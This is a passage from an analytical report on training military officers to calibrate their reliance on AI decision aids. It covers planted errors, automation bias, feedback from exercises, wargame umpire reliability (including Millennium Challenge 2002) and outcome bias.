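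People who had experienced the missed alarms monitored the system more carefully for faults the aid hadn't reported, and overlooked fewer of them. But they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and were just as likely to follow a wrong one. As with the letters T and O, practice with one kind of failure didn't protect people from another. An officer's main danger is following a wrong recommendation, so trainers should plant wrong recommendations, not just leave out warnings.

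The experiment suggests that experiencing failures is more effective than hearing about them, though 24 people is a small sample to base a training programme on. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this field, is more pessimistic, concluding that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to miss problems an aid doesn't report and to follow its wrong advice. The reduction in overlooked faults in Bahner and colleagues' experiment is a partial exception, but their result for wrong diagnoses is consistent with the review.

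### An AI that keeps giving the same wrong answer

People may respond differently to two aids that make the same number of errors, depending on what the errors are. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people in Britain decide from ten symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's diagnosis, and could then change their answer. They judged 60 patients with each of two AI tools.

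The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and the other mostly on dengue cases (a class imbalance), so the second tool diagnosed dengue too often. To compare the two fairly, the researchers chose 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each.

| | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 55% | 12% |
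| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |

With the dengue-heavy tool, people rejected more of the wrong advice but also nearly all of the right advice. They apparently noticed that it kept diagnosing dengue, which the instructions had described as very rare in Europe, and stopped taking its advice. If trainers keep planting the same error, officers could learn to dismiss every recommendation of that type, even the correct ones.

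Yet over the 60 patients, people also became more likely to choose dengue, even before seeing the AI's answer for a patient. Von Felten and colleagues see this as the AI worsening base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The result suggests that people can absorb a false base rate from an AI's answers even after being told the true one.

That conclusion needs some caution because dengue really was common among the invented patients. The researchers generated equal numbers of cases of each disease, so someone who chose dengue more often may have judged the task correctly even if they misjudged how common dengue is in Europe. Trainees who hear that errors are rare and then see many planted ones are in a similar position. The study also can't show what happens when an aid's errors are rare, because half of each tool's advice was wrong, and the researchers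 describe no feedback that might have helped people learn.

### Four possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell trainees the true error rate, but they would also have to apply it, which people find hard. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, which makes it as accurate as the warning sign. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have it, but even physicians often give a much higher figure.

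Some researchers recommend using counts instead of percentages. A trainer could tell the officer, "In training, 24 of the 31 recommendations with this sign were wrong. In service, expect about one in seven." She would have the corrected figure without dividing any odds, but the figure may not replace what she has learned from practice. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that people search differently depending on whether they learned how common targets are from experience or from instructions.

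Trainers could instead split the training into two blocks. In the first, they would plant many errors, disclose this to trainees, and score only whether trainees could tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They could even present recommendations in pairs, one right and one wrong, and ask which was wrong. Trainees would be unlikely to mistake that 50% error rate for the aid's normal one. The second block would use the normal error rate and teach trainees how often to accept the aid's recommendations.

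The second block would have to be long, since 50 recommendations would contain only one error on average. It should also come last. In Wolfe's experiments, people who had seen a burst of common targets kept expecting targets to be common after they became rare. This helped them find weapons, but it would make officers override the AI too often. Feedback in the second block would probably weaken those expectations, since feedback strongly affected people in the studies that Caruso and colleagues reviewed.

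Third, trainers could reweight the scores, counting each planted error as 1/15 of a case (2% divided by 30%) and each right recommendation as 1.4 cases (98% divided by 70%). The 240 wrong recommendations with the warning sign would then count as 16 and the 70 right ones as 98, just as in service. A trainee would get her best expected Brier score by giving a recommendation with the sign a 14% chance of being wrong.

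Reweighting corrects the score for the planted errors but gives trainees little reason to look for them. Someone who always said "2%" would score 0.0196, and someone who knew the sign and used it perfectly would score 0.0177. In a class of ordinary size, chance would easily hide that difference. Trainees would also still see the aid fail in 15 of 50 cases. Reweighting is therefore more useful for the trainers' records than for teaching.

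Finally, trainers could copy planted errors from the aid's real failures. This wouldn't correct the error rate, but the other remedies depend on planted errors resembling real ones. Dividing the odds by 21 works only if the warning sign is as common among real errors as among planted ones. If it appeared with 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, a recommendation with the sign would be wrong about 8% of the time in actual use, not 14%. Invented errors may also look unrealistic. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which airport screeners thought this of about a third of the planted images, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that it could make the system less effective.

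A collection of real failures contains only the errors that somebody noticed. Those are likely to be the obvious ones, but officers most need practice with subtle errors. Trainers could find some of these by running the aid on old cases with known outcomes and collecting everything it got wrong. They should include several kinds of failure so that officers don't learn to look for only one.

Nobody has compared these remedies for AI advice. The most promising combination starts with a block of errors copied from real failures, and trainers tell officers that these errors are planted. A long block at the natural error rate follows, along with a sheet that gives the corrected counts. Some false alarms may remain, so at the end of the second block trainers should measure how often officers override good advice.

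### When the aid gets better

All of this gets harder as the aid improves. If its error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, a trainee has a 78% chance of seeing no errors in 50 recommendations, and would need to see 598 recommendations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. After training with 30% errors, she would have to divide the odds of an error by 85 instead of 21. A recommendation with the warning sign would be wrong only 4% of the time, so she should override on the sign alone only if a wrong acceptance is at least about 25 times as harmful as a wrong override.

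The error rate officers face may not fall that far, because a headquarters with a better aid will probably ask it harder questions. The average error rate could then be much lower than the rate on these harder questions, so trainers should calculate the correction separately for each type of question. With a better aid, trainers would also have to score more recommendations to find failures worth copying. Collecting 50 failures takes about 2,500 scored recommendations at an error rate of 2%, and about 10,000 at 0.5%.

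## Which military exercises give answers worth learning from

Officers may need to see hundreds of recommendations with known outcomes before they can learn where an AI aid fails. Some military training could supply these in an afternoon, but other training produces only a handful of decisions in two weeks, and officers never find out whether a different decision would have turned out better.

Robin Hogarth, who introduced the idea of wicked learning environments, illustrated it with an early 20th-century New York doctor known for spotting typhoid early. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story. The doctor thought the tongue was the best guide, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction. He was always right because he was spreading the disease with his hands, and each success made him more confident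 in a worthless method.

An officer could learn to trust an AI aid in the same way. Suppose the aid warns that a crowd is hostile, so soldiers point their weapons at the crowd, and the crowd turns on them. The aid appears to have been right, so the officer trusts its next warning more.

Hogarth and colleagues explain such mistakes by comparing the setting where people learn with the one where they use what they have learned. They call the environment kind if the two differ only by chance and wicked if they differ systematically. In their main example, a manager uses a test to choose job applicants. He sees how well the high scorers work but never how the low scorers would have done, because he didn't hire them. If he also gives his hires excellent mentors, their success makes the test look better than it is. A bigger sample might not help him, since it would have the same gaps.

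Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts who judge well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on the same two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for observable signs to predict what will happen, and the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander can therefore learn which signs come before a building collapses, but they argue that nobody can learn to forecast distant political events well, because history is too irregular.

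Their paper describes a case of misplaced confidence from Kahneman's military service. He assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after watching and interviewing each one, he felt sure how they would do in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. A feedback sheet could fail in the same way if an officer accepts the record it shows but feels no less certain about the next recommendation. Trainers should therefore check whether her later decisions change.

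Kahneman and Klein say that warfare, like poker, is very uncertain but regular enough that good moves reliably improve the odds. If they are right, an officer can learn to make better decisions in war, provided she gets enough practice and feedback. They also cite a 1992 review in which James Shanteau found real expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. The Canadian analysts' record suggests that his finding about intelligence analysts was too sweeping.

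### How many decisions are enough

Suppose an officer makes the right choice in a proportion $p$ of $n$ scored decisions. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If she is right 80% of the time over 50 decisions, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so her true rate could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Over 12 decisions, the same formula gives a margin of about 23 points, which puts the upper end above 100%, so it is too rough for so few decisions. A better method gives a range of about 52% to 94%, which means she might be excellent or barely better than a coin toss.

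If she and the aid disagree on a quarter of the questions, a session of 50 questions gives her only about 12 useful decisions. Cutting the margin of error to 5 percentage points would take about 250 disagreements, or 1,000 questions.

Measuring improvement is harder still. If she gets 70% right in one exercise and 80% in the next, with 50 decisions in each, the 10-point gain has a margin of error of 17 points. Trainers would need about 140 decisions in each exercise to reduce that margin to 10 points. They could also combine the results of a whole class to find out whether the training worked overall, but that wouldn't show whether it helped her.

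These figures assume that the decisions are independent. In a real exercise, many recommendations may depend on the same report, just as the ten reports all came from one informant. If 50 decisions come in ten batches of five, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 17 independent decisions. The margin then rises from 11 points to 19.

The table compares four kinds of training. The numbers of decisions are rough assumptions.

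| Task | What trainers score | When the answer comes | Decisions per trainee | Does the aid behave as in service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying vehicles in recorded images | The identification, against a confirmed answer | Within seconds | 100 an hour | Yes, if the images are typical |
| Predicting faults or supply needs | The prediction, against later records | At once with old records, otherwise days or weeks | Dozens a day with old records | Mostly, if it sees only what was known at the time |
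| Instrumented field exercise | Predictions about positions, against the log | Within hours | 12 major decisions, or 40 with short predictions | Partly, because some of its information is simulated |
| Choosing a course of action | The result of the chosen plan only | Hours or days | A few per exercise | Hard to tell |

### Recorded images

Identifying vehicles in recorded images gives feedback about as useful for learning as forecasting tomorrow's rain does, because the officer sees the correct answer seconds after her final decision. At 30 seconds an image, she could make 200 decisions in under two hours. Trainers can use the same software as headquarters and rerun it on the images whenever the developer updates it.

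The images may be unrepresentative. Trainers can use pictures from past operations only if someone confirmed what each vehicle was, perhaps by reaching it on foot. Vehicles that soldiers could reach may have been easier to see than the rest, so the aid would look more accurate in training than it is in service. It would also look too accurate if its developer had used the same pictures to build it. Trainers can avoid both problems by photographing their own tanks and decoys, including some under nets or in bad light, and not sharing the pictures with the developer.

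### Maintenance and supply records

Predictions about equipment and supplies are also fairly easy to check. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) gives equipment diagnostics and logistical planning as examples of work with clear measures and feedback. *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers* (Chmielewski, 2026) describes a US Army team demonstrating an AI maintenance tool to troops who were preparing their equipment for an exercise. Trainers could score whether an AI aid's diagnosis matched the fault a mechanic later found, or whether a convoy used as much fuel as the aid predicted.

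Acting on a prediction can make it impossible to learn whether it was right. If the aid predicts that a pump will fail and mechanics replace it, nobody finds out whether it would have lasted. An officer who accepts every warning never sees a false alarm, so she can't tell when an aid gives far too many. Trainers could have mechanics test the pumps they remove, or use records from before the unit had the aid, when nobody replaced a pump because of its warnings.

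Old records also let the officer get her answer immediately, instead of waiting weeks for a part to fail. But trainers must give the aid only the information that the unit had on the day of the prediction. If someone has since corrected the records, the aid will do better in training than it would with the incomplete entries it gets in service. The recorded answers may also be wrong, for example if a mechanic recorded the part he replaced when a different one was broken.

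### Field exercises

At the US Army's National Training Center in the California desert, visiting brigades fight an opposing force with lasers instead of bullets. The center's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2025) require every squad to carry a kit that records its position, and sensors on soldiers and vehicles register hits. If a patrol's kit loses its position, the trainers with the patrol report its location every 15 minutes or 400 metres.

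Trainers can use the log to check a prediction such as whether an enemy company will be within a kilometre of the northern bridge at 4 a.m. The log is much less useful for judging whether moving the reserve was a good idea, because trainers decide many of the results. They inspect each vehicle's sensors to confirm what hit it, rule on shots from sniper rifles that have no laser transmitter, and can revive a dead leader so that the leader's training continues. If a column drives into a minefield and loses several vehicles, the senior trainer may count only the leading ones as destroyed and revive those behind. That may be more realistic, but the losses from following an aid's bad route then depend on the trainer's judgment.

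Feedback can be quick. The U.S. Army's *The Game Tape Shows All* describes a unit that filmed platoon live-fire runs with a drone and played the footage in the review after each run. The bigger problem is how few decisions each officer makes. A visiting brigade receives tactical orders until the 14th training day, so an officer who makes one major decision a day about whether to rely on AI advice might make about 12 in total. Trainers could get 40 or more judgments from her by asking for short predictions that they can check against the position log.

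The aid may also perform differently in an exercise than in war. The center simulates some of the aircraft and other sources that supply intelligence, and soldiers playing the enemy may not fight as a real enemy would. An aid that has trouble with real drone video could do well on tidy simulated reports, and the officer would learn to trust it too much.

Past exercises might be more useful than live ones for this kind of training. Army Research Laboratory's *Army researchers unlock the power of performance data to enhance Soldier lethality* (2026) describes a new searchable database that combines sensor records from the Army's combat training centers with trainers' written assessments. Trainers could pause a recorded battle, give the officer and the aid the reports available at that point, ask both where the enemy will be in three hours, and then immediately show them where it was. With enough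 recorded battles, the officer could make hundreds of such decisions without traveling to a training center.

The National Training Center's records may not be good enough yet. Grossman (1995), in *Conducting Warfighting Experiments at the National Training Center*, warned that gaps in the center's data and the statistical weakness of a single exercise limited what people could learn from its numbers. Using many exercises would reduce the statistical weakness but would not fill the gaps. A 2017 doctoral dissertation, *Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition*, still recommended improvements to the center's hardware and software.

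### Choosing between plans

An officer who overrides the aid's identification of a tank still finds out whether the aid was right, but if she overrides its plan, she sees only how her own plan turned out. Hogarth and colleagues describe a related problem, the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after one bad experience and so never discover that it was usually good. Suppose the aid's plans succeed 70% of the time and hers 60%. The first of the aid's plans she tries has a 30% chance of failing. If it fails and she then refuses all the others, she can't learn from later results that refusing them was a mistake.

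Trainers could run both plans in a computer simulation. But if one plan succeeded 70% of the time and the other 60%, they would need to run each about 170 times before the margin of error was as small as the difference. The answer would also depend on the quality of the simulation, just as the result of a wargame depends on its umpire.

Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested an aid of this kind with ten employees of a simulation company, none of whom had military experience. They used a drone, a patrol boat, guards and other units to protect a simulated site from threats such as intruders and false alarms. In half of the runs, a language-model assistant suggested which unit to send next. Its suggestions were credible, but it distracted people and they handled the threats no better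 or faster with it.

The designers had written a solution for each threat, so the correct answer was known. If the rules called for sending a security guard to a lost civilian, sending the guard was correct. But each person faced only 19 threats with the assistant, 5 in one run and 14 in another. Someone who handled 80% of those correctly would have a margin of error of 18 points, too wide for them to learn much about how well they used the assistant.

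Some choices have no right answer even in principle, because people disagree about what matters. Cohn and colleagues studied how medics decide whom to treat first. One medic may start with several moderately injured soldiers to save the most lives, while another starts with the most badly hurt. If an aid recommends starting with the moderately injured and a medic overrides it, she may not have made a mistake. Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 decisions per scenario to describe one person's priorities accurately, but they had to settle for fewer.

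### The case for training under ambiguity

Anthony Pfaff, who directs research at the US Army War College, thinks the military pays too much attention to whether AI is reliable. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he accepts reliability as a standard for an aid that identifies vehicles, since people can check its answers. He rejects it for an aid that writes plans or judges what the enemy intends, because a plan may fail even if it was the best available, or succeed despite resting on a coincidence in the data.

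Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have right answers, and mysteries, which don't. He expects machines eventually to solve most puzzles about where the enemy is, leaving soldiers to interpret, challenge and adapt what the machines produce. If he is right, practice on tank images would prepare officers for work that machines will take over. He would have staffs check, over repeated decisions, whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations and revise them as conditions change. ITEC's *Training Trust* (2026), a conference talk, similarly calls for training that simulates "epistemic conditions, not only procedural tasks", which means reproducing the limits on what people can know.

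Officers can check many predictions about the enemy, such as whether they will cross the northern bridge before dawn, and many claims that a plan depends on, such as how long the reserve needs to reach the bridge. Pfaff is right that a score can't settle which plan was best, but scored practice can still help an officer judge one. If she has learned from it that the aid underestimates travel times at night, she has good reason to doubt a plan that leaves ten minutes to spare.

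Judging a language model's advice by its plausibility is also risky, because people in Jones and colleagues' experiments didn't learn to distrust a consistently wrong model without feedback. Scored questions would show officers how often the aid's plausible explanations are false.

Simple scored tasks can therefore train one part of the skill, judging how likely the aid is to be right about a particular kind of fact. We can only guess whether this also helps officers judge whole plans. Kahneman and Klein think that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, and often can't tell where their skill ends. For example, a financial analyst may be good at predicting how well a company will do and wrongly assume that she can also tell whether its shares are underpriced. An officer with excellent scores on tank images could likewise become overconfident about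 judging the aid's plans.

Trainers could give officers some practice at recognising that limit. Klein considers it part of expertise to notice when a situation fits no familiar pattern. Trainers could mix in some questions of a kind the aid has not been tested on, such as images of a new enemy vehicle, and see whether officers notice and become less sure that the aid is right.

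## Wargames in which an umpire decides the outcome

In a wargame, players make decisions for forces that exist only on a map or in a computer. No position log or maintenance record can show whether an attack would have worked, so an umpire or a model has to determine what happens next. This process is called adjudication. OpAnalytics' *Adjudication*, background reading for a wargaming course in Australia, explains that adjudication can cover anything from one unit detecting another to a major battle. If trainers used these rulings to score an officer's decisions about when to rely on AI advice, her score would depend on the umpire as well as on her.

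In some games, an umpire follows fixed rules, dividing the attacker's strength by the defender's and looking up the ratio in a table. The table may give the same result every time or require a roll of the dice. A computer model can apply such rules to far more units. In other games, expert umpires read both sides' plans and decide what would happen. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, writes that experts can rule on moves the rules didn't foresee, and can describe success or failure more meaningfully than a count of losses does. But their rulings take a lot of time and can be swayed by opinion and bias.

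Many games mix these methods by giving a referee formal rules to work with. CSIAC's *Hybrid Adjudication* describes a hypothetical game in which a referee photographs coded pieces on a table and marks the units involved so that software can do the calculation.

### One river crossing, two rulings

Suppose an AI aid recommends that a battalion cross a river tonight at a bend held by one enemy company. The officer in charge had planned to wait for more artillery, but she accepts the recommendation and gives the crossing an 80% chance of success.

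The first umpire uses a table. The attacking battalion has 12 points of strength and the defending company has 4, and under the table's rules an attacker with a three-to-one advantage gets across. The second umpire, an engineer, sees that enemy guns can reach the only place where the battalion could build a pontoon bridge. He rules that shells destroy the bridge after the first hundred soldiers have crossed.

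Both rulings are defensible. The table may reflect the average of many past battles, but it leaves out the bridge. The engineer has noticed the bridge, but he may exaggerate the danger because bridges are his speciality. The officer made the same decision with the same information in both cases, but she was right to accept under the first ruling, with a Brier score of 0.04 for the move, and wrong under the second, with a score of 0.64.

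A third umpire might ignore the battle and rule that the crossing succeeds because everyone must be on the far bank to practise an advance the next morning.

### What a wargame's result can show

Robert Rubel is a retired naval aviator who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), he says that umpires who are free to decide outcomes sometimes start from the situation the game's sponsors need and work backwards to battle results that would plausibly produce it. He concludes that such games can reveal defects in a plan but can't show "who would win".

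Rubel has more confidence in games that follow fixed rules, provided the rules represent combat well. Players can then work back from the result to find out what caused it. But dice can make the results of even these games misleading. In one classroom game, the side with the smaller fleet could hit its enemy only by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die. It did so five times in a row, which has a probability of about 3 in 10,000, and crippled the larger fleet. One of the losing players complained that he was playing "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Players would have seen that this result was a fluke if they had repeated the game a thousand times, but most wargames are played only once.

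A ruling can also mislead people when no dice are involved. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, commanders had to act fast to avoid terrible losses. A few experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them for quick, aggressive decisions. The commanders struck first and won easily, and the verdict afterwards was that fast, networked command worked very well. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the leaders had behaved too unrealistically for the game to support that verdict. An officer who had accepted an AI aid's advice to strike at once would have received a perfect score and drawn the same doubtful conclusion.

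Downes-Martin (2013) objects more broadly in *Adjudication* that wargamers treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when adjudicators are dominant players. On this view, the engineer at the river did as much as the officer or the enemy to decide the battle. An officer who faces the same umpire all week may learn to predict his rulings, which would improve her scores even if her judgment of the aid didn't improve.

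### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over adjudication concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise run by US Joint Forces Command. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded "Red", a fictional country resembling Iraq or Iran. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes how Red attacked the American "Blue" fleet with missiles and explosive-laden speedboats as it entered the Gulf, and sank 19 ships in five or ten minutes. The controllers then refloated the ships and continued the exercise.

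Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), shows how much two rulings on the same attack can differ. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare judged that Blue had lost several major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that it had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship. Staff later found a flaw in the simulation that had stopped Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The retired officer removed the hits by those air-launched missiles, but this reduced Blue's losses by only one ship, so the flaw doesn't explain the disagreement.

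Van Riper says the controllers based their figure on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. General Buck Kernan, who ran the command, told Zenko he had little choice, because real troops were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. But Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that an adjudicator also ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. Of these reasons, only the adjudicator's concerned whether Red's attack would have worked.

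If an AI aid had warned Blue's commander that Red could sink his major warships and he had overridden it, his decision would have been scored as wrong under the naval expert's ruling but right under the controllers'. Trainers should at least record why an umpire made each ruling and exclude rulings made to keep an exercise on schedule from officers' scores.

Zenko thinks most accounts rely too heavily on Van Riper, who already doubted the ideas the exercise was testing. Senior officers denied rigging it. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* described the exercise as its most extensive and realistic assessment of those ideas so far. But Zenko found that the same report says the controllers eventually restricted Red until "the end state was scripted", which supports Van Riper on that point.

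### Why umpired games are still useful for teaching

Blue's commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, told Zenko that losing his fleet was a "eureka" moment, and he later set up at least 20 teams to attack his own side's plans. He could learn that his fleet was vulnerable without knowing whether Red would really have sunk 19 ships or 12.

Rubel likewise values games for showing players how parts of a problem fit together. He describes a disaster exercise in which a state agency learned that it had to request federal help formally instead of waiting for it to arrive. That lesson did not depend on the umpires' rulings. Japanese officers rehearsed their plan for the 1942 Battle of Midway in a wargame, and one question raised there was more valuable than any ruling. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed theirs. The officers apparently ignored the question, and the Americans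 later carried out such an ambush.

Downes-Martin also limits his criticism of common adjudication methods. He says they break down on new problems, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict, and in games used to explore rather than to educate officers about well-understood situations. An umpire may therefore judge an ordinary river crossing fairly well but misjudge one under attack by a new kind of drone. Unfortunately, an officer might want an AI aid's advice most in the second case.

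An umpire's reasons can teach an officer more than a score of 0.64 would, even if the umpire's ruling is wrong. If the umpire explains that guns can reach the bridge, the officer can check the range on the map and ask whether the AI took it into account.

### Who judges an AI's plan?

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments in which AI recommends plans. In July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools to help operators choose an aircraft and weapon for each target, and crews with the tools competed against crews without them. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, whose team ran the series, says the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three.

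General Claude added that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of choosing an infrared weapon when there was too much cloud for it to work. He didn't tell The War Zone how many of the ten options were viable, who had judged them, or by what standard, so the figures show that the AI was faster but not that its advice was better. He blamed some of the errors on the two-week schedule and expected developers to fix them.

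His example does suggest a standard that trainers could use. They can determine before the exercise whether an infrared weapon can see through a given layer of cloud. They could list such technical limits, plant a few options that violate them, and score whether officers notice, without anyone ruling on who would have won. This would test only part of an officer's judgment, though, because a viable option may still be a bad one.

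The Army's Command and General Staff College held an AI-supported wargame in November 2025. *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (Delaporte, 2026) quotes an article reporting that the AI sped up the work and helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. The article recommends that AI-based wargames become the default in the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year, and that every field officer learn to check AI results quickly and override them when necessary. Scoring officers' decisions about when to rely on AI would train this skill. The reported gains in speed and use of doctrine are not evidence that planners override the right results.

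Language models can also help run an exercise. Corson and Kuemmerlein (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the final exercise of the Army's civil affairs course. Two people used AI to rewrite more than 2,000 pages of material for it. The AI also writes messages from invented fire chiefs and student activists, and answers staff questions about the scenario. Corson and Kuemmerlein treat everything it writes as a draft that a person must approve.

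They also say that a searchable scenario helps staff adjudicate events consistently with its "ground truth", the facts that the designers invented, such as where enemy saboteurs are hiding. Trainers can fairly score an officer on those facts because the designers fixed them in advance. But the scenario doesn't establish whether her plan to catch the saboteurs would have worked. Naval wargamers writing in War on the Rocks welcome more technology in their games but deny that it necessarily makes the analysis more rigorous.

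### An umpire who is right 80% of the time

Suppose an umpire's rulings match what would really have happened 80% of the time, and his errors are random. An officer is 90% sure of each of her decisions, and she really is right 90% of the time. The umpire will rule that she was right if they are both correct or both mistaken:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

Her feedback sheet will show that she was right 74% of the time when she said 90%. She will conclude that she is overconfident, although she is perfectly calibrated.

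The Brier score makes this worse by rewarding her for adopting the false doubt. Her expected score is about 0.22 if she keeps saying 90%, but it improves to 0.19 if she says 74%. A proper scoring rule encourages people to state the probability of whatever the trainers record, which here is the umpire's ruling.

The same error can also teach her to distrust a good aid. An aid that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right only 74% of the time. With the 80% threshold from the two-bridges example, she should accept this aid's recommendations, but the umpire's errors would teach her to override them.

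Trainers could correct the figure if they knew how accurate the umpire was. With an 80% accurate umpire, someone who is right a proportion $p$ of the time appears to be right $0.2 + 0.6p$ of the time. An apparent 74% therefore corrects to $(0.74 - 0.2)/0.6$, or 90%. But dividing by 0.6 also magnifies chance variation. Over 50 decisions, the margin of error grows from about 8 percentage points to about 20, and bringing it back to 8 would take about six times as many decisions.

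Trainers would also have to measure the umpire's accuracy. They could ask him to rule on disguised episodes from real battles or instrumented exercises whose outcomes they know. But his errors might be systematic. If he always underestimates how long a crossing takes, correcting for his average accuracy won't remove the mistake, and officers will learn to make it too.

### When the umpire and the aid are the same model

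The aid's errors are more dangerous when the umpire makes them too. Suppose the aid makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. Three umpires each rule on all 100 and make 20 mistakes. The first makes his mistakes independently of the aid. The second is a related language model that accepts 12 of the aid's 20 wrong recommendations. The third is the same model as the aid and accepts all 20.

| Rulings on 100 recommendations | Independent umpire | Related model | Same model |
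|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations ruled wrong | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations ruled right | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| How often the aid appears to be right | 68% | 84% | 100% |

All three umpires are 80% accurate, but officers learn to trust the aid too little with the independent umpire and too much with the other two. If the same model were both aid and umpire, an officer who correctly overrode all 20 bad recommendations would be marked wrong every time, and she would score best by accepting every recommendation.

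The last column is an extreme case, because a language model can give different answers to differently worded questions and might catch some of its own errors as umpire. Using another company's model as umpire doesn't guarantee independent errors, since both models may have been trained on much of the same text. Trainers would have to test both on questions with known answers and count the mistakes they share.

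A similar problem could arise if a language model plays the enemy. An aid built on the same model might predict that enemy's moves unusually well, and officers would expect it to predict real people's moves as well as it did the model's.

When the aid is wrong, a human umpire who reads its confident explanation before ruling may come to believe it, as many participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments did after arguing with a model. Trainers should therefore have the umpire rule without knowing which plan came from the aid.

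### Three ways to make rulings more reliable

Trainers could ask several umpires to rule separately. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. Trainers could also score only the moves on which all three agree. The table shows how each method would affect the results for the officer who is right 90% of the time.

| Method | Moves scored | Rulings that are right | How often she appears to be right |
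|---|---|---|---|
| One umpire | 100% | 80% | 74% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| Majority of five | 100% | 94% | 85% |
| Only moves on which three agree | 52% | 98% | 89% |

Scoring only the agreed moves nearly removes the false doubt, but it discards almost half of an already small number of decisions, probably including the hardest. An officer might be right on 98% of the agreed moves and 80% of the disputed ones, and a record of only the agreed moves would make her overconfident about the disputed ones. Mandel and Barnes faced a similar problem because they could score only the Canadian forecasts with clear outcomes.

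These figures also depend on the umpires making independent errors. Officers who attended the same staff college may all misjudge the river in the same way, and three copies of one language model would mostly make the same errors. If the umpires always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every move but be right only 80% of the time. The officer would then appear to be right 74% of the time, however many umpires ruled.

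The other option is to replay the move many times in a simulation. If the river crossing succeeds in 700 of 1,000 runs, trainers can compare the officer's 80% forecast with 70%. The squared gap is then 0.01, rather than 0.04 or 0.64 depending on whether a single attempt succeeded or failed. But if the model leaves out the guns that can reach the bridge, every run will have the same error.

Trainers can best correct for bad luck with replays and for one person's errors with independent umpires. They could combine the two methods by having experts look for missing factors before the simulation runs. That would be a lot of work for one decision, so it makes sense only for a few important moves that the class will discuss in detail.

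Trainers can still base routine scoring on the facts a plan depends on, because they can check those without an umpire. If the officer accepts the crossing without noticing that enemy guns are in range of the bridge, she has made a mistake whether or not the umpire lets her battalion cross.

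## Judging reliance decisions by their results

Suppose an officer thinks an AI aid's recommendation is 75% likely to be right, and wrongly accepting it would do four times as much harm as wrongly overriding it. She should accept it only if it is more than 80% likely to be right, so she overrides it. If her estimate is accurate, overriding 100 recommendations like this would do 75 units of harm, counting each wrong override as one unit, while accepting them all would do 25 × 4 = 100. Overriding is the right choice, but the aid will turn out to have been right three times out of four, and each time she will seem to have rejected good advice.

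When an instructor reviews the decision with her after the exercise, both know how it turned out. The instructor could give her a lower grade by judging the quality of the decision by its result (outcome bias). Both could also come to believe that the result had been foreseeable, and so that she should have known the aid was right (hindsight bias).

### The same decision with a different ending

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated his physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across pairs of cases that differed only in the result, they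 rated the success higher 44% of the time and the failure higher 9% of the time.

When the last eight students were also asked whether results should count, seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successes higher on average.

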